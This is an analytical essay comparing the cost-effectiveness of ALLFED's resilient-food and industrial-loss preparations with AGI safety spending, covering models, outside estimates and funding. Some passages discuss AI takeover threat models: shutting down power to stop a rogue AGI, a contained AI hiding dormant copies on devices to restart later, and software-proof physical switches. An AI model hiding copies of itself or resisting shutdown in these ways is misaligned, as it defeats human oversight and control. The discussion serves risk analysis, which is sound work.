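People might also deliberately cut the power to stop a rogue AGI. The 2021 paper mentions this possibility in one sentence. Gruetzemacher treats it as the last step in a planned escalation, for use when humanity would otherwise lose control permanently, and notes that an electromagnetic pulse could be used to cut the power.

AI could also make it easier to engineer a pandemic that keeps power workers at home. Denkenberger (2025), in *ALLFED emergency appeal*, lists this danger beside AI-enabled cyberattacks, without estimating either. It may be possible to prevent a blackout in a pandemic by protecting these workers. In 2025 ALLFED studied protective equipment for vital workers and emergency air filters for their workplaces. Some countries could make enough filters within a year, but a fast-spreading pandemic would also require other methods.

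### A plan for farming without industry

Protecting the American grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost about $20 billion, and protecting the world's grids would cost about $100 billion, not including defence against cyberattack. The backup plan costs tens of millions of dollars because it is mostly instructions, practice and a way to send messages.

Denkenberger and colleagues assume pre-industrial yields of about 1.3 dry tons per hectare. One group at the London workshop estimated that 300 kilograms of rice feeds a person for a year, so a hectare would support about four people. Farmers would burn wood from landfills for phosphorus and potassium, and plant peas, beans and peanuts to add nitrogen to the soil. To clear new land without chainsaws, they would cut a ring of bark from each tree, let the tree dry out and then burn it. The researchers conclude that this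 could feed everyone if the food and the people were in the same place.

To bring them together, cattle and horses would pull cars and railway wagons, and ships would go back to sails. Wheeled transport is much more efficient than walking, and the animals can eat plants that people can't. It is uncertain whether there would be enough trained animals. Moersdorf and colleagues assume one head of cattle for every five hectares of crops, and point out that modern cattle were not bred for work.

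The most concrete item is a $5 million shortwave radio network. Ten large stations could transmit across oceans to 4,000 receivers, each with backup power and a laptop and printer to print instructions. The equipment would stay disconnected from the grid so that an electromagnetic pulse could not destroy it. About 80% of the world's population would live within about 40 kilometres of a receiver, a day's travel without motor vehicles. Each receiver would still have to serve about 1.6 million people on average. The first message would be that a plan exists and nobody needs to panic, followed by instructions for safe water, heating, tools and food.

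In 2021 much of the plan was still theoretical, and its authors wanted to test the instructions on people with no farming experience. ALLFED has since worked out some of the engineering, including how to convert a household oven into a wood-burning stove, and has studied generating electricity from cars that run on wood gas. It has also estimated how much food animal-powered farming could produce in a nuclear winter without industry. It is quite plausible that nuclear winter and the loss of industry would occur together. In another ALLFED model, a war between the United States and Russia could destroy 3% of the world's industrial infrastructure but cut output by 25% through broken supply chains.

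### The comparison with AGI safety

The 2021 paper again has two sets of inputs. Model 1 combines Denkenberger's judgement with a poll of the audience at a 2018 effective altruism conference in San Francisco. Model 2 uses Sandberg's judgement.

| Money spent on preparation | Ratio to AGI safety, Model 1 | Confidence that preparation is better, Model 1 | Ratio to AGI safety, Model 2 | Confidence that preparation is better, Model 2 |
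|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last dollar | 20 | 88% | 0.05 | 50% |
| Average over the budget | 100 | 95% | 0.2 | 76% |
| The next dollar | 5,000 | over 99% | 20 | 99% |

The 2019 draft has the same figures. The last dollar is the 30 millionth in Model 1 and the 50 millionth in Model 2, although the published table labels both as the 40 millionth.

In the middle row of Model 2, preparation is on average only a fifth as cost-effective as AGI safety, yet it is the better choice in 76% of draws. This happens because a few extreme draws dominate the mean for AGI safety, as probably happened in the food paper. The published 5th and 95th percentiles are 10⁻¹³ and 8 × 10⁻¹² of humanity's long-term potential per dollar for preparation, and 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 5 × 10⁻¹² for AGI safety. Judging by the geometric midpoint of each range, preparation is four or five times as cost-effective in a typical draw. But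 Sandberg's inputs imply a mean of about 2 × 10⁻¹² for preparation, so a ratio of 0.2 puts the mean for AGI safety at about 10⁻¹¹, twice its 95th percentile. A donor who wants to maximize expected value should follow the mean if the extreme draws describe a real possibility, but the 76% is a better guide if they come only from a number of researchers close to zero.

The ratios for the next dollar again depend on what counts as past spending, which Denkenberger and colleagues put at less than $100,000. If $10 million of the money spent on organic farming and open-source tools also counts, the ratio of 5,000 falls to between 200 and 300, and Model 2's ratio falls from 20 to about 0.6, which would put AGI safety ahead. They respond, much as they do for resilient foods, that the cheapest steps remain undone, such as collecting instructions for making farm tools and giving them to governments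 and owners of protected radios.

In the food paper's test of pessimistic inputs, AGI safety became more cost-effective than the next dollar spent on preparation after seven changes in Model 1 and four in Model 2. However, one of the four is a cost of $5 million, which is not pessimistic because it is the low end of Sandberg's range. Either the figure is a misprint or three pessimistic inputs were enough.

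### Why the two models disagree

Preparing a year sooner is worth 0.07% of humanity's long-term potential in Model 1 and 0.00017% in Model 2. For a global loss of industry, the largest disagreement is over the share of the harm that preparation would prevent.

| Global loss of industry, mean values | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 1 higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 0.3% | 0.09% | 3 |
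| Long-term potential lost | 16% | 7% | 2 |
| Share of that loss averted | 40% | 3% | 13 |

Together these make the global part of Model 1 about 100 times as large. The 40% is hard to believe for $30 million, which is less than half a cent per person on Earth. It comes indirectly from the poll, which asked the audience how much potential humanity would lose with and without the preparation. They chose from wide brackets, and half chose "10% to 100%", which the model records as 30%, so nearly all of the 16% average depends on how the model treats that bracket.

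Participants in the London workshop, who discussed a pulse over the eastern United States, were less confident. One group calculated that £30 million was only about ten pence per American. Another doubted that people would be able or willing to follow the instructions, or that food would reach the cities before many had died. A single radio broadcast can reach many people, which weakens the point about cost per person, but the doubts about behaviour and distribution make Sandberg's 3% look closer to the truth.

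Even so, replacing 40% with 3% would lower Model 1's average ratio only from 100 to a little over 70. Most of that average comes from losses of about a tenth of world industry, which in Model 1 have a 3% chance of happening each year and do 13% long-term harm. The 13% comes from the food paper's survey, where it was an estimate for a different disaster, a 10% food shortfall. Sandberg's range for the harm has a mean of about 0.03%. (The paper's text gives 0.4%, but that fits neither its table nor its results.) The 3% annual chance also looks high. No solar storm, attack or pandemic has caused a lasting loss on that scale since 1945, and at 3% a year the chance of going that long without one would be about 10%. The past is an imperfect guide because cyberattacks are a newer danger, but Model 1's large lead depends mainly on the 3% annual chance and the 13% harm.

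### Could losing industry help in the long run?

A commenter on the 2019 draft accepted that such preparation deserved at least 1% of the AI safety budget, but objected that the models leave out a possible benefit of the disaster. Building more capable AI requires supercomputers, while safety research needs them much less. A collapse of industry might therefore give safety researchers time to catch up, and a delay of a thousand years would be a small loss compared with the whole future.

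Denkenberger agreed that this was possible and suggested adjusting the model's moral hazard input to allow for it. He replied that a longer wait would expose humanity to more supervolcanoes and asteroids. He said safety research would also suffer, because a society without industry could support far fewer researchers, who "would just be doing math on paper", and there would be none if civilization collapsed altogether.

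In the 2022 paper's estimate, AGI puts about 5.5% of humanity's potential at risk. Even if losing industry removed that entire risk, the disaster would do more harm than good, because the damage is 16% in Model 1 and 7% in Model 2. But the net loss in Model 2 would be only 1.5%, and there could be a net gain if AGI puts more than 7% of the future at risk. For that, the delay to AGI would have to remove nearly all the risk, which seems unlikely if those who rebuild industry face the same problem with less knowledge. The preparations also keep people alive and cooperating while industry is down. They don't restart the chip factories, so they would preserve much of any useful delay.

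### Which AI catastrophes could food help people survive?

Gruetzemacher divides losses of control over AI into cases where regaining control is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible. Food preparedness is mainly relevant to the first kind, because measures to contain the AI could cause a famine. Authorities might shut down data centres and networks, which would disrupt food supply chains. If that failed, they might shut down power and production, harming billions of people.

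The suitable foods depend on the type of shutdown. If the networks failed but the power stayed on, factories could still make bacterial protein or sugar, as long as managers could coordinate supplies without the internet. People without power would need hand tools, draft animals and shortwave radio. The outage might be long, because a contained AI could leave dormant copies on ordinary devices and restart when the power returned. Authorities might have to search for these copies before restoring power. If that took more than a year, farms would run out of diesel and yields would fall to the lower levels that Moersdorf and colleagues predict.

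Gruetzemacher calls food "probably the lowest hanging fruit" for making such shutdowns survivable, because the research already exists. Leaders who expect people to still have food may be more willing to cut the power in time. An AI that foresees this may also be less inclined to attempt a takeover. In that case, food preparedness would reduce the risk from AGI itself, a benefit the 2021 model omits.

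But being more willing to shut down the grid is dangerous if the alarm is false. Gruetzemacher wants very strong verification first, and concedes that it may not be available quickly. The benefit also depends on three uncertain conditions. The AI must be dangerous enough to justify a shutdown, it must be weak enough for a shutdown to work, and leaders must be holding back because they fear famine. Gruetzemacher does not estimate how likely these conditions are.

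Food would do little against an AI that already controlled the power supply and the weapons, or that set out to kill the survivors. For those cases Gruetzemacher recommends security engineering, such as physical switches for shutting down power stations that no software can override. *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?* makes a similar distinction for households. It recommends a week or two of food and water for "messy middle" disasters, but expects personal preparation to help little in the most catastrophic ones.

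Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, goes further and argues that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. This is true of resilient foods if extinction would happen regardless. The objection is weaker if resilient foods make a life-saving shutdown possible, or feed people after an AI-run cyberattack from which humanity would otherwise recover badly. Its weight depends on how much of the danger from AI comes from catastrophes that leave survivors.

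## Outside estimates, funding decisions and shorter AI timelines (2021–2026)

Several people have made their own estimates of what this work is worth, and their answers differ enormously, partly because they count different things. For example, a famine that killed billions of people but left a civilization that later recovered would be the worst event in history by number of deaths, but it would count for nothing in a model of human extinction. In a model of humanity's long-term potential, its weight would depend on how well the survivors rebuilt.

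### Sempere's rerun of the 2018 model

Nuño Sempere's *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021) kept ALLFED's 2018 model but changed the inputs. He thought the model was too optimistic about cost overruns and how much ALLFED's work would help in a disaster, among other things. His inputs lowered the chance that the next dollar does more good in resilient foods than in AI safety from 95% to about 50%. The chance for spending $100 million was 15%, which he thought was too low.

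Sempere distrusted ALLFED's 95% after this, but he still called the case for an organization in this area "relatively solid". That seems fair, since an even chance of beating AI safety is a good result to donors who already rank AI safety first. He had more doubts about ALLFED itself. Some of his colleagues thought its work was poor, and he couldn't find out its budget or staff numbers. He wanted independent experts to judge the work, which the Unjournal reviewers later did for one paper. According to Denkenberger, Sempere recently said he respects ALLFED more now.

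### Buhl's estimate of long-term benefit

Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities, a research organization, built a separate model in a 2023 post. Buhl spent about ten hours on it, then another five to ten after comments from ALLFED's staff. The modeled project was a series of pilots costing $10 million to $100 million, meant to show that people could scale up resilient foods quickly in a nuclear winter.

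The model multiplies three estimates: the existential risk from nuclear war this century (about 0.18%), the share of that risk that good national food plans would remove (5% to 30%), and the chance that the pilots would get such plans adopted (15% to 60%). Buhl based the last two ranges on intuition. The result was about $260 million for each 0.01% reduction in existential risk, with a rough 70% range from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The software's result varied from run to run and was occasionally negative, so Buhl ran it 11 times and took the median.

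Since 0.01% is 100 microprobabilities, Buhl's figure is $2.6 million per microprobability. The 2022 paper's median for resilient foods, 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar, equals only $5,000 per microprobability. Denkenberger gives the papers' median for AGI safety as $2.5 million, almost the same as Buhl's figure for food, so resilient foods lose their claimed advantage if Buhl is right.

Most of the gap comes from different estimates of the harm a war would do. Buhl put the existential risk from a full-scale nuclear war at 0.12% to 2%, while the 2022 survey answers ran from 1% to 90%. Buhl also left out 10% shortfalls as trivial, and was two to five times less optimistic about what such projects achieve. One explanation Buhl offers is that the survey respondents were considering all the effects of a nuclear war, not only famine. But food can't repair most of the other damage, so respondents who thought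 this way should have given preparation a small share of the credit, rather than the 30% they gave it.

Buhl's median may be too pessimistic for a donor who wants to maximize expected value. The midpoints of the ranges, with the 0.18% risk, give a reduction of about 0.012% for $55 million, or roughly $0.5 million per microprobability. The median is about five times worse, probably because most draws have little nuclear risk and a few have a lot. The mean cost for AGI safety is also below its median, so on the fairest reading of Buhl's inputs, resilient foods and AGI safety are within about a factor of ten of each other in cost-effectiveness. Buhl thought the project was worth doing, but gave it only about a 10% chance of ranking among the ten best on Rethink Priorities' list.

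### Lives saved now

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) estimated in 2024 that $1 million spent persuading governments to prepare for sudden global cooling would avert 6,000 deaths on average. That is about $170 per life saved, which would make the spending about 30 times as cost-effective as a typical charity recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to help people in poor countries.

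CEARCH estimated that each year there is about a 1 in 400 chance of an eruption or war that cools the land by at least 1°C, with volcanoes the main source of risk. For mild cooling, it assumed an 80% chance that nobody starves, an 18% chance that food trade stops and 3% of humanity dies, and a 2% chance that governments also fail to adapt and 6% dies. On average, about 0.7% of humanity would die. The policy experts CEARCH consulted gave two advocates working for five years about a 25% chance of winning a major policy change in one country.

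So open trade, rationing and less animal feed would also prevent most of the deaths that advocacy could prevent. CEARCH thought resilient foods would be decisive only if trade broke down or the cooling was extreme, and that people would struggle to build the factories in those conditions. Vasco Grilo, a researcher who reviewed the report, calculated that a policy change affecting only resilient foods would avert less than 1% as many deaths in CEARCH's model. The figure of 30 is therefore good evidence for food policy but weak evidence for most of the foods in the 2014 book. It also doesn't bear directly on AGI safety, because CEARCH left out the long-term future.

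ALLFED replied that CEARCH had underestimated both the chance of nuclear war and the number of weapons that would be used. It also argued that without research, advocates would have no tested plans to offer. ALLFED also counts moving crops and planting more land as resilient foods, which makes resilient foods more useful in mild disasters than CEARCH's figures suggest.

Grilo thought the estimate was about eight times too high, and tested it against the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which cooled the land by about 1°C. Grilo calculated that CEARCH's assumptions for a world without food trade imply that the eruption would have killed about 2.6% of humanity, or 27 million people. The recorded toll in Europe was 65,000, and even after a large correction for unrecorded deaths, Grilo estimated that only 0.2% of Europeans died. CEARCH answered that few people in 1815 depended on imported food, and that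 a famine spread across Asia or Africa might have gone unnoticed. The point about imports is good, because export bans could starve a modern importing country even in a mild winter, but the 3% is still a guess.

### Extinction

In *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, Grilo also estimated the yearly chance that nuclear war wipes out humanity at 5.93 × 10⁻¹², or about 6 in a trillion. Grilo was a contractor for ALLFED but was giving personal views.

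The calculation starts with a 1.31% yearly chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war, taken from the forecasting site Metaculus. Grilo gives a 4.22% chance that the war leaves the world with too little food even if people share it equally, waste none at home and eat the edible animal feed, and a one-in-a-million chance that such a shortage ends in extinction. Multiplying the three gives a yearly extinction risk of 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰. Grilo then takes the geometric mean of this and a much lower figure, 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, based on the death tolls of past wars.

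The one-in-a-million figure is the weakest step. It comes from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, so it is the chance of dying out in an ordinary year. Using it for the aftermath of a global famine assumes that the famine doesn't make extinction more likely. Grilo mentions that Luke Oman, a co-author of a well-known nuclear winter study, guessed 0.001% to 0.01% for a very severe case, which is 10 to 100 times higher. Even with Oman's guess, the result would be tiny compared with the 0.001% a year that Grilo assumes for extinction from AI.

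On these numbers, resilient foods are a very poor way to prevent extinction. Even if $80 million of preparation removed the entire risk for 20 years, each one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of extinction would cost about $670 billion.

Grilo calculated that extinction risk per dollar of existing spending is 60 million times as high for AI as for nuclear war, and concluded that donors worried about extinction should fund work on AI. The calculation counts the $4 billion a year spent on nuclear risk in general, very little of which goes to food, so it makes resilient foods look less neglected than they are. Grilo also guessed that the best AI grants are much less than 60 million times as cost-effective as nuclear ones, because nuclear war has indirect effects.

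Denkenberger's case depends on those indirect effects, but Grilo considers global collapse very unlikely and recovery from it extremely likely. If the worry is that a damaged civilization would build AGI with bad values, Grilo would rather work on AGI directly. This seriously challenges the survey's estimate of a 13% loss from a 10% shortfall, which relies on a long chain of indirect effects. But Grilo says that using extinction as a stand-in for long-term damage is a "crucial consideration" that needs more research, so Grilo's estimate doesn't settle how much long-term potential a famine would destroy.

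A commenter on Buhl's post directly estimated that complete protection against sun-blocking famines until 2100 would raise that potential by 0.38% on average, with a range from a 0.74% loss to a 2% gain. A loss is possible because protecting some countries could give more influence to governments with poor institutions. The estimate is very speculative, but it shows how little anyone can say with confidence about the long-term effects.

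### ALLFED loses its main funder

ALLFED's largest funder for years was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which supports work on global catastrophic risks. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* lists SFF grants to ALLFED of $140,000 in 2019, $1.15 million in 2021, $427,000 in 2022 and $1.16 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy has never funded ALLFED, although it gave a team at Penn State University about $3 million for research on emergency food. Open Philanthropy's staff discussed ALLFED again in 2025 and did not find a fit for funding.

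At the end of 2024, ALLFED learned that SFF would give it far less because the fund was turning to AI safety. Denkenberger appealed for $800,000 to avoid halving ALLFED's budget. He argued that resilience was "competitive with AI safety" for the next dollar, even if AGI arrived soon, because AI could itself cause catastrophes. This claim was much weaker than the 2022 paper's ratios of 100 and 400.

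By November 2025, ALLFED had nevertheless halved its budget and reorganized. Garcia (2025) reported in *Support ALLFED at a critical juncture for global food resilience* that several food projects were on hold and that keeping the core team and main projects going for a year would take about $400,000 more than ALLFED expected from large funders. SFF had almost stopped funding catastrophic-risk work outside AI and AI-driven biological threats. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts that year's round at $34 million, with 86% for AI and 7% for biological risks, which leaves about $2.4 million for everything else.

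In 2025, Longview Philanthropy gave ALLFED a sizeable grant to work on a United States policy that would automatically pause biofuel production in a global food shock and free the crops for people to eat. This is close to what CEARCH recommended.

*Historical EA funding data* (2025) suggests that the growth in AI funding mostly added to other spending rather than replacing it, since other spending stayed about flat over roughly five years. A commenter on the piece objected that ALLFED and several similar groups had shrunk. Denkenberger had hoped to avoid competing with AI safety for money, but did compete with it at SFF.

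### The 2026 restatement

Denkenberger returned to the comparison in a 2026 comment on *Introducing Impact List*. Impact List is a website that ranks people by the expected value of their donations, and its default assumptions make AI existential risk the most cost-effective cause. Denkenberger granted that outside analyses put ALLFED "closer to on par with AI Safety" than ALLFED's own papers do, and he suggested using the site's AI figure for ALLFED too.

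The site's creator agreed that ALLFED needed its own analysis and had AI models draft one. The draft assumed that a donation to a resilient-food organization achieves a third as much per dollar as Buhl's pilots, which works out to about $8 million per microprobability.

| Estimate | Work funded | Cost per microprobability |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 paper, median | Resilient foods | $5,000 |
| Buhl, median | Resilient food pilots | $2.6 million |
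| Impact List | A resilient-food organization | about $8 million |
| ALLFED papers, median | AGI safety | $2.5 million |
| Impact List | AI safety | $1.2 million |

Denkenberger replied that ALLFED has received little money, so an additional dollar should achieve more than the average dollar in Buhl's estimate. He added that ALLFED now plans cheaper pilots, such as growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions. Garcia puts the cost of that experiment at $100,000, which is 1% of the low end of Buhl's budget. The one-third looks arbitrary, but removing it only brings the cost back to Buhl's $2.6 million, about twice Impact List's figure for AI safety.

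He also argued that the comparison had hardly changed since 2021. AGI now seems closer, which leaves fewer years in which a food plan might matter. But the chance of nuclear war in any one year has risen with the war in Ukraine and the destabilizing effects of AI, and the chance of an engineered pandemic has risen too. He also expected total spending on AI safety to go far beyond the $3 billion in the papers, especially counting the stock options of safety staff at AI companies, which would lower the value of the next dollar spent on AI safety. He accepted that the old figures for the next dollar spent on food are out of date, but said food was still better than AGI safety after "hundreds of millions of dollars". The 2022 paper's ratios stop at the 100 millionth dollar. With logarithmic returns, the 300 millionth dollar spent on food would be only twice as good as AGI safety in the S model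 and about 1.3 times as good in the E model.

### Testing the claim

The number of useful years (20 in the S model, about 75 in the E model) matters most. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks AI may beat top experts at virtually all tasks within a few years. Food shortages would not end immediately, because people or machines would still have to build farms and factories. But if the group is roughly right, five useful years is a reasonable and possibly generous assumption, since ALLFED still has to finish the plans.

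Cutting the useful life to five years divides the S model's ratios by 4 and the E model's by 15. Doubling the AI risk halves the ratios, and doubling AI safety spending doubles them. The table shows how these changes affect the ratios for the 100 millionth dollar spent on resilient foods.

| Assumptions | Ratio to AGI safety, S model | Ratio to AGI safety, E model |
|---|---|---|
| As published in 2022 | 6 | 4 |
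| Five useful years | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Five years, AI safety spending four times higher | 6 | 1 |
| Five years, AI risk and AI safety spending both four times higher | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Five years, AI risk four times higher | 0.4 | 0.07 |

Denkenberger's conclusion holds in the S model if spending on AI safety has quadrupled while the risk has stayed the same. That would be odd, because the progress that brings AGI closer has also made many people more worried about it. If the risk and the spending rise together, their effects cancel out, leaving only the effect of the lost years. Food disasters would then have to be four times as likely each year to restore the S model's ratio, and fifteen times as likely to restore the E model's.

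It is also not obvious that AI safety spending will far exceed $3 billion. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* estimates that spending was $114 million in 2023, including about $32 million from AI companies. If spending doubled every year, the total from 2023 to the end of 2027 would be about $3.5 billion, close to the papers' assumption. Spending may well have grown faster. Kairos, a group that recruits and trains people for AI safety, has raised $50 million for two years from a single funder, and company salaries and stock could add a great deal. But if AGI arrives early, there is less time to spend the money, so Denkenberger can't assume both short timelines and a very large total unless spending is growing extremely fast.

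Short timelines also raise the cost in Buhl's estimate, because it counts nuclear risk over the rest of the century. With five useful years instead of 78, the median cost rises from $2.6 million to about $40 million per microprobability, and the more favourable estimate rises from $0.5 million to about $7 million. Both are well above Impact List's $1.2 million for AI safety.

The case for the next dollar holds up better. In the S model, the published ratios of 400 for the next dollar and 6 for the 100 millionth imply that about $1.5 million had already gone to resilient foods. SFF's grants suggest that ALLFED has spent roughly $5 million since. If all of that counts as spending on resilient foods, the ratio for the next dollar falls from 400 to about 90 in the S model and from 100 to about 40 in the E model. With five useful years, the ratios fall further, to about 23 and 3. They still favour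 resilient foods, provided returns are logarithmic.
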